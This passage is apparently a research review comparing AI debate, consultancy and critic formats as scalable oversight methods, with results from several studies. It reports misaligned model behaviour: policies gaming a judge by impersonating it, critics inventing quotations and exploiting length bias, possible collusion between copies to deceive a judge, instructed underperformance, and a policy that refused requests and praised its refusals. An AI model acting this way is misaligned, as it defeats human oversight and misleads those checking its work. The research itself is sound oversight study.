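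Some of these results are worse than their accuracy suggests. Michael and colleagues also scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who answered 50-50 and stopped at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 for human debate, −1.24 for human consultancy, −1.20 for GPT-4 debate and −1.16 for GPT-4 consultancy, so only human debate did better than answering 50-50 at once. Judges were overconfident when they felt nearly certain, and confident mistakes lower the score heavily.

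*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between language models clearly helped a weaker judge. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't read the story being debated picked the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
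| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Debate recovered about three-fifths of the accuracy the model judge lost by not reading the story. Human judges could tell fairly well when they were right. Discarding verdicts given with less than 75 per cent confidence left 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of the remaining verdicts were correct. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference.

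The most encouraging result, from Khan and colleagues, is that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the correct answer improved more than the one with the wrong answer. The study measured persuasiveness by how often a judge chose a debater's side. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. If both trends continued, debate would become more useful as models improved, and consultancy would become more dangerous.

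All of this relied on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge would have no way to find out. A real dispute has an equivalent only if there is evidence the judge can trust, such as an experimental result or a program's output.

### When nothing is hidden

Google DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine sets of questions. In three, the arguing model could read an article that the judge could not. In five, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science, both had the same information. The last set combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in the main experiments, and four models served as judges.

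Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, the results depended on what the judge could see:

| Judge | Debate against no help, article hidden | Debate against no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Better | Worse |

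The DeepMind team thinks Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so when nothing was hidden, it wasn't a weaker judge that debate could help. That leaves two informative judges in the last column, and they gained little or nothing. On the tasks with an article, every judge did best by just reading it. Much of debate's success in the earlier studies may therefore have come from delivering evidence rather than helping a judge reason.

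The team suggests another explanation. Developers train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them, and some training in it might help. Increasing the debate from one round to three made no significant difference, and neither did showing the judge worked examples. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied more on its own reasoning than on the debaters'.

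### Is consultancy a fair baseline?

In the comparisons so far, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which probably makes debate look better by comparison. A judge who believed every consultant would be right on half the questions. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the consultant and could choose its own answer, it was right on 84 per cent of the questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 84 per cent on those questions.

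Michael and colleagues chose the even split because they meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones. Forcing a consultant to lie lets researchers study that situation with mostly honest models. The even split also gives consultancy and debate the same starting odds, so a judge can't do well in either by trusting the expert's record.

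Later studies use stronger baselines. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. In double consultancy, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* introduced, the judge hears one consultant for each answer, but the consultants don't respond to each other. Comparing double consultancy with debate shows whether the judge benefits from the exchange or just from hearing both sides.

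The DeepMind team reanalysed its data as if the models had chosen their own sides. Under open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's wrong answers about as readily as its right ones. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones.

Those two effects can cancel out. Suppose a model answers 84 out of 100 questions correctly. A judge who accepts every answer is right 84 times but catches no errors. If debate leads the judge to accept 90 per cent of the right answers and reject 40 per cent of the wrong ones, the judge is right about 82 times and catches six of the 16 errors. That may well be the better judge for training, where accepted errors do the most harm. In the actual data, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than debate on the hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks,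 the best debate judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

Roger wanted an even harder test, in which the consultant is first trained to be as convincing as possible. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that these debate experiments don't generalise to other oversight methods, and proposes measuring how strongly each method rewards telling the truth over deceiving.

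### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues removed forced lying from both debate and its baseline, open consultancy, and hid no information from the judge. In debate, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. After two rounds of further argument, a weaker judge rules the solution right or wrong. In open consultancy, the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

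*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested three pairs of models on 976 programming-contest problems and two on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from example grids. A June 2026 update added hard mathematics problems for three of the pairs.

They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying right solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. If 61 per cent of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 61 per cent but a macro-F1 of only about 38 (out of 100). The table gives the judges' scores in four formats:

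| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
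| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. Simpler instructions for the judge reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair on code to 7 points, because they improved the judge's performance under consultancy. Most of the improvement from debate came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three pairs that debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right ones as before.

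Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for success. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution. The critic was better in the three successful pairs, but about as good as the judge in the other two. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that difference alone isn't enough for success.

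Second, the judge must check the critic's claims and not just repeat them. The team read samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem. The successful judges had done so in at least 88 per cent of the sampled verdicts, under both consultancy and debate. The rate fell from 82 per cent under consultancy to 31 per cent under debate for gpt-oss 20B, and from 67 to 53 per cent for Qwen3 4B. With a critic present, these two judges tended to summarise the arguments and decide without checking them.

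Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in two, so we can't tell from this experiment whether either one is enough on its own. Both may also reflect more capable models.

It is also unclear how much checking the successful judges did. With a critic, they scored within 3 points of the critic itself, as one would expect if they had copied its verdict. In the update, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 88 per cent when the critic was right and 47 per cent when it was wrong. Question difficulty might explain part of that drop, because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. Still, the team suspects that much of the benefit comes from the judge accepting a better critic's verdict without checking it. That is useful while the critic is sincere, but gives no protection if it lies.

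Further rounds of argument added almost nothing on code and puzzles. In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without them 94 to 99 per cent of the time. A developer labelling answers could therefore use one critique instead of a full debate. This takes less computation and resembles the earlier experiments with model-written critiques. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap on code, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from using more computation.

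In mathematics, debate's wins over consultancy overstate how much it helped the judge. Debate significantly beat consultancy for two of the three pairs, but consultancy was the worst format for all three. Judges did better when they saw the solution alone, because the proposers' defences persuaded them to accept wrong solutions. Compared with showing the solution alone, debate made no difference with gpt-oss, full debate lowered the score by 5 points with the weaker Qwen pair, and debate raised it by about 5 points with the larger Qwen pair. This objection doesn't apply to the successes on code and puzzles, where debate beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points.

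Julian Michael, who co-wrote the 2023 study that used human debaters, raised two objections in the comments on the update. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate because judges approve more solutions under consultancy. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed smaller but still significant gains of about 11 points on puzzles, 8 for the larger Qwen pair on code, and 2.5 and 5 for the two successful pairs on mathematics.

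Michael also objected that a critic that is allowed to agree is an assistant grader, whereas oversight has to work against an adversary. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format isn't adversarial. The same problem arises in the dispute about consultancy, where letting models argue for what they believe makes the baseline fairer but also removes the dishonesty that debate is supposed to defeat.

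### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike a science fiction story they haven't read, vaccines and the climate are subjects people already have views about, and a dishonest debater could exploit those views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with human judges whose beliefs were either mainstream or sceptical. Debate beat consultancy for every kind of judge. Human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time after debates. Language models instructed to play people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent when the debaters knew which role the judge was playing. The models may have started with an advantage, because their training data probably covered these subjects well.

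Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) controlled for judges' initial beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the human judges began with a true general belief about their subject and half with a false one. Each judge chose between two specific claims before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

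Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy changed it from 51.3 to 48.8. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance, so judges who became completely unsure and guessed would also have risen to about 50 per cent. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the 9-point difference between their final scores.

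Combining judges' verdicts seems to help. The majority verdict of a group was right 43 per cent of the time before debates and 62.5 per cent after. Discussing the question as a group afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Language models gained less than people in the same study. When the researchers gave the models no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which probably isn't. Most of these models already knew far more about the subjects than the people did, so their accuracy had less room to rise and further to fall. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a cheap model judge will react to a debate as a person would.

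Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a different prior belief, that the AI is usually right. They gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on three of the four questions. Everyone could question the model before answering, and half first read its arguments for both answers, a format close to double consultancy.

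Reading both arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, which was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 without. A participant who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75. But participants who read both sides deferred less to the model, multiplying the odds they gave to its answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with 5.0 for the others. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, which matches the DeepMind finding that hearing an opposing case helps mainly when the model is wrong.

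In a second experiment, people could check a model's answers online. They became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. Research guidance written by the same model gave them no overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they had longer conversations with the model. They may have succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model, which would stop helping once the model knew everything they did. An oversight method should therefore have to beat both simple deference and an unaided judge.

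### Prompted debaters and trained debaters

The theorems about debate concern fully trained debaters. In the judging studies with language models, researchers instead prompted models to debate, sometimes with a selection step, and most of the models had already been trained to be honest. This can make lies easier to catch than they would be in practice. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes this problem in a New York University project that asked people with no programming experience to judge arguments about what a piece of code would output. The team dropped the project mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

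Selecting the most persuasive of several arguments is a rough substitute for training. Khan and colleagues found that this made judges more accurate, but the DeepMind team found no significant effect from choosing among four versions. More capable debaters helped slightly in the DeepMind study, mostly when the judge couldn't see the article. Neither result shows what a model would learn from thousands of rounds of reward for winning.

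The experiments also use looser debate formats than the proofs do. Debaters argue in ordinary prose, and the judge weighs the whole transcript instead of checking a single disputed step. Results from free-form debate therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorems. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

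Training could also change the value of each part of a debate. Rebuttals hardly affected verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but those critics had no incentive to invent faults. If a critic were rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, the proposer's reply might keep the critic from gaining by inventing faults. The reward can also make a helpful critic harmful. When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters in 2026, the critics learned to exploit the judge's blind spots unless a word limit restricted them.

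## Training experiments on debate against a single-model baseline

A model rewarded for winning debates may learn to find real errors or to fool the judge. In the most direct test of this so far, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with and without an opponent, under the same judge, and compared both with the results of training on the correct answers.

### The main experiment

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

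In the baseline, the policy writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The team samples the judge's verdict eight times, and the reward, $r$, is the share of favourable verdicts. In debate, the policy also acts as a critic and writes a short critique before the judge decides. The critic's reward is $1-r$, so if six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, the policy gets 0.75 as the generator and 0.25 as the critic. The generator and the critic can both reason at length in private, but the judge sees only what they present. The team uses the correct answers to set rewards only in the RLVR runs, and in the other runs uses them only to measure results.

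| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.63% | 3 |
| AI judge after a critique | 74.74% | 4 |
| Correct answers (RLVR) | 77.30% | 1 |

Debate's share of the recoverable gap is therefore

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45.$$

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate's peak is the higher of the two. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45 per cent figure is less certain still, because it depends on a single RLVR run. If RLVR's true accuracy were at the bottom of its 95 per cent interval, 75.85 per cent, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap.

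The two methods differed more after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less often. Under debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't tell when the baseline's accuracy has peaked, so the 2-point difference between the peaks understates the practical benefit of debate.

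The baseline policy learned crude tricks, adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its responses by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generators trained by debate didn't develop these habits, though they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. A plausible reason is that a critic gains by exposing such tricks, but Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable.

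They also tried two simpler remedies, and both did worse than the baseline. In the first, the judge picked the better of two solutions, which is the kind of comparison that preference optimisation and reward modelling learn from. The policy exploited this judge faster because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the second, the policy had to write in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

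### Why the critics needed a word limit

In most runs, the critic's instructions were to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. But its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A prompt asking for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour. The trained critics pointed out missing steps, but they also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

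In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because it had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the work that accuracy then collapsed. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game.

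Debate therefore gave the generator an opponent but didn't make the judge robust. In the two-turn version, the critic sees the solution, can tailor its attack to it, and gets no reply. Kenton and colleagues expect a critic to hack the judge unless the rules restrict it. A word limit worked here because the judge's weakness was length, and a different weakness would need a different rule. A critic that wins nearly every debate is a warning sign even without an answer key, but one that wins slightly too often through a less obvious trick would be much harder to notice.

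The limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic could tell the economist in 150 words that a table on page 60 covers the wrong years, but might need more to explain why a study's statistical method can't support its conclusion.

The judge may also limit how much critics can achieve. When the team held the solutions fixed and rewarded the policy as a critic using the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. It improved slowly when it was rewarded only for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too reluctant to change its mind.

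Elasky and colleagues found that untrained debate helps when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone. Kenton and colleagues' policy began slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems, so it may not have had that advantage at first. Training can create the advantage, but only if the judge also responds to the arguments.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

For a harder test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve the problems itself. The baseline policy hacked this judge faster, and a single critique helped less than it had with the stronger judge. Adding a rebuttal by the generator made no difference with the standard judge but helped the weak judge a good deal, bringing its accuracy with three turns close to what the standard judge had reached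 with two.

The debates got worse. Critics invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and generators' rebuttals used capital letters, bold type and accusations. Yet the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it saw both sides, and the generator's first solutions improved.

In another test, the team instructed the generator to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was close to that of the normal runs. Debate was again more robust than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model following a prompt can drop the behaviour more easily than a model that has acquired a harmful goal in training.

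According to the blog post, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, a condition that none of these tests examined. If two copies of an already misaligned model cooperated to deceive the judge, the critic could stay silent about the generator's errors. The team hopes to avoid this by starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

### What debate training cost

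Debate took more training steps to reach its peak. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and used about half of each batch to train the critic instead of the generator. Each solution also needed a critique, and the judge had more to read. Sharing one network between the two roles halves the memory that separate networks would need for the policy, but learning in one role may interfere with the other.

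The comparison of peaks doesn't hold total computation equal, but this doesn't disadvantage the baseline, because more training made it worse. Debate's lower learning rate is a more serious complication, since smaller updates alone could delay reward hacking. Training a baseline at the same rate would show by how much. The lower rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because debate also reached a higher peak, and accuracy collapsed in the debate runs without word limits.

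### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems, with Qwen3 30B as the policy and Llama 3.1 8B as a weaker judge. Debate again produced more accurate solutions than training with the judge alone, and less accurate ones than RLVR. But the critics learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a four-turn version, some critics first agreed that a solution was right and then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

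An example shows how solutions can improve under such a judge. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. At first the judge accepts 90 per cent of the right solutions and half of the wrong ones, so 82 of its verdicts are correct. After the critic has learned to bluster, the judge accepts 40 per cent of the right solutions and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, so only 50 verdicts are correct. But the judge is still 30 percentage points more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one, compared with 40 before, so training still pushes the generator towards right answers, only more weakly. This holds as long as the critic's tricks work about as well against right solutions as against wrong ones.

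Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two experiments to the tasks. Wells and colleagues' policy could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why its reasoning was restricted to 768 tokens. A policy with little mathematics left to learn mainly has to recover skills it already has. The limit on critiques also differed. Wells and colleagues' critics had the same 768 tokens, which allow several hundred words, far more than the 50 to 150 that restrained critics in the other experiment.

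The findings about critics conflict less than they seem to. Kenton and colleagues' critics also bluffed with the weakened judge, but accuracy still improved. Wells and colleagues' main comparison is also limited evidence because it used only one random seed. When they used the policy's own starting model as the judge, the differences between the training methods disappeared, probably because that judge could already classify nearly all the solutions correctly.

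### Does the critic need training?

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, used best-of-N sampling as a stand-in. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. They could then calculate, without training any model, which solutions would win if the generator, the critic or both had optimised against the judge.

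To see how hard this pushes, rank the 50 solutions by score, with 50 the best. If the generator draws 10 at random, with repeats allowed, and submits the highest-scoring, it submits the solution of rank $k$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{50}\right)^{10} - \left(\frac{k-1}{50}\right)^{10}.$$

The best solution therefore gets submitted only 18 per cent of the time. To represent an optimised critic, the experimenters first rank the critiques by how much they lower the judge's score and apply the same formula to them, then rank the solutions.

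On programming problems, optimising solutions against the judge alone made them win more often but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic raised their accuracy, and a rebuttal raised it further. On visual puzzles, optimising against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and debate added to that. On proofs written for the checker Lean, a critic helped but a rebuttal did harm. Giving the generator extra words to think with, to match the length of the debate, didn't account for the gains on code and puzzles, but on the proofs it helped more than debate did.

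Optimising the critic as well made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. An ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough, which casts doubt on the idea that debate works because both sides keep improving. On some programming problems, a more optimised critic helped by computing a specific input on which the program failed. On one problem where even the best critiques found no such input, choosing the most persuasive critique made the results worse.

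A follow-up analysis on the same page separated two benefits of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging critique helped very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit may come from a less noisy score. Noise reduction can't fully explain the results of Kenton and colleagues, because their baseline also averaged eight verdicts. It may still explain part of them, since repeated verdicts on one text vary less than verdicts given after different critiques.

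The two teams disagree about fixed critics. Kenton and colleagues report that early debate runs with critics that didn't learn did no better than the baseline, and conclude that training the critic alongside the generator is essential. One explanation for the disagreement is that choosing among 10 samples gives a generator little opportunity to find what a fixed critic misses, while a long training run gives it much more. Arcadia Alignment's experiment also works on one question at a time, so it can't reinforce a trick that works on every question. Such tricks spread easily in training. Kenton and colleagues found that success with an AI judge carried over to new problems better than success with RLVR did, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are the same on every problem while mathematical skills are more specific.

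| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3 30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without private reasoning |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6 35B, one-word verdicts |
| Tasks | Hard mathematics | Easier mathematics | Code, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N |
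| Length of critiques | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Accuracy with a critic, against the judge alone | Higher, and stays high | Higher | Higher on all three tasks |
| Critic's effect on the judge | Stays reliable for longer | Rejects more right answers | Fewer wins for wrong answers on code and proofs |

Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider its result on critics conclusive. The main experiments used 28 questions at a cost of about $500 each, and the estimates became noisier as optimisation increased. The critics couldn't reason privately, so they often proposed several faults and withdrew them before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. A generator optimised enough to exploit a prompted critic might still need a trained opponent.

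### Earlier attempts to train debaters

In 2023, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train debaters about as capable as Claude 2 on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Anthropic trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent over 50 steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent. But more skilled debaters did not clearly make a given judge more accurate. The gain seems to have come from training the judge, which a developer can do only on questions with known answers.

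A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a gain from training the debaters while the judge stayed fixed. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo tuned on human verdicts. For each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches and estimated how confident the judge would end up in that debater's side after each. Ordinary DPO would record only which speech did better. Their variant also used the size of the difference, by setting the target probability that speech 0 beats speech 1 to

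$$\sigma\big(\gamma\,(r_0 - r_1)\big),$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the judge's expected confidence after each speech and $\gamma$ is 7 for debate. If the judge's confidence would be 0.8 after one speech and 0.6 after the other, the target is about 80 per cent.

Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants in the same way produced no similar improvement. The debaters also nearly doubled the amount they quoted from the story, while the consultants appeared to quote less. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they had probably learned to exploit the original judge.

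Averaged over training, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time after debate and 68 per cent after consultancy. Double consultancy, where neither side replies to the other, reached 75 per cent. One-turn debates, with no chance to reply, worked as well as two-turn ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from the judge seeing evidence for both answers rather than from rebuttal. The experiment also depended on hiding text from the judge, the condition under which debate had already looked best without training.

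### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, a protocol from the theorems. In this protocol, one side splits a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long stories, and larger models checked the simplest claims.

Training produced almost no improvement. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 in the main runs, although it trained directly on the checkers' verdicts. The prover's reward remained mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator rated nearly all of them close to 50 per cent.

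Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because good incentives at equilibrium don't guarantee that training will find the equilibrium. The theorems do leave that gap, but this experiment is weak evidence that it caused the failure. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, so the prover hardly changed and training didn't get far enough to test the incentives. Small models, shallow debates and unreliable checkers are enough to explain that. Guan and Hou list these limits, note that they didn't test obfuscated arguments, and say that their results don't refute the protocol. The result does suggest that a developer would have to teach models to split claims sensibly before starting debate training. Even the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

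### Debates about images

In their original 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues used a search algorithm to play both debaters, so neither had to be trained. They hid a picture of a handwritten digit from a small image classifier, which acted as the judge. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge classified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. With six pixels chosen in a debate, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

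Part of that rise comes from an easier task, because the judge chose between two digits in the debate but among ten without it. The experiment also had no consultancy baseline, so it couldn't show whether a single agent choosing the pixels would have done as well.

A 2026 re-run added that baseline, using six sets of images and a judge that saw 4 of 36 squares. It measured how often the agent proposing an answer was right. With a fixed judge, this accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points as a lone agent optimised harder, because the agent found rare combinations of squares that misled the judge. Adding an opponent mostly prevented the decline. At full optimisation strength, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than the lone agent. However, averaging the judge's verdicts over random squares, with no agent choosing them, did nearly as well as the best debate on every set.

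Debate's advantage largely disappeared when the judge trained on the games it would have to judge. On handwritten digits, a lone agent reached 94.4 per cent and two-turn debate reached between 93.4 and 94.1 per cent, depending on the scoring rule. In this setting, debate mainly made the judge harder to exploit, and it added little once training had done the same. In the other experiments, too, debate's clearest benefit was to limit hacking. This result doesn't support the hope that debate lets a judge settle much harder questions, but it hardly tests that hope, because the judge was a small classifier that looked at four squares and couldn't follow an argument.

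### Tasks with no checkable answer

The experiments described here trained debaters only on tasks with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues expect tasks without such answers to be harder, because a judge may find it more difficult to tell sound reasoning from flattery and plausible argument.

Open-ended tasks also offer more to criticise. A correct solution to a mathematics problem contains few real faults, so a critic attacking it has to quibble or invent them. Even an excellent report on quantitative easing contains debatable choices throughout, and a critic rewarded whenever the judge rules against the report has no reason to separate trivial faults from serious ones. The judge would have to weigh them itself, which it lacks the skill to do.

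Mathematics may make debate look worse than it is, partly because Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic exposed a faulty step, the answer could still be right by luck, and the judge might have to solve the problem again to find out. A research report is judged partly on its reasoning, so a demonstrated flaw counts directly against it.

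Other researchers have changed the critic's task so that confident but empty criticism earns less reward. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one specific requirement that a piece of writing probably fails, and an external validator checks only that requirement. Like the original form of debate, this narrows a dispute to one point that somebody can verify. It works only where such a validator exists. For a report, the validator might be a search of the cited studies. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the critic earns a reward when it identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on the criticism and the revision improves that aspect, so it gains nothing by condemning good work. But a model judges all of this. The critic could still learn to exploit that judge, and no opponent is rewarded for exposing it.

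Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected human judges' mistakes more reliably than those of weaker models, yet automated training depends on model judges. They also tried panels of model judges, which might be harder to fool, but no panel method significantly improved accuracy. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority adopted the right one. The opposite was true of mixed panels, so a developer who uses a panel should probably combine different models.

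Kenton and colleagues accept that a trained critic may lie, because the developer discards the critiques and keeps only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. But the same network plays both roles, so a model that has learned to invent quotations as a critic also writes reports. The experiments measured the accuracy of its solutions and did not test whether it had become more deceptive in other work.

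The team suggests training with small models and, where there is no answer key, measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. That would be a useful next experiment, but a powerful judge can also be wrong. A judge of this kind gave high scores to Liu and colleagues' policy, which refused requests and praised its own refusals. Having experts check a sample of the finished reports would be slower and more expensive, but it would catch tricks that fool both judges.

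## Studies that put several oversight methods on one scale

Most experiments compare a method with its own baseline (for debate, a single model), so they can't show whether debate beats amplification. A few researchers have looked for a measure that would apply to several methods.

### Eleven proposals judged by argument

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked the same four questions about each proposal:

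- Outer alignment: would we like a model that really pursued the training objective?
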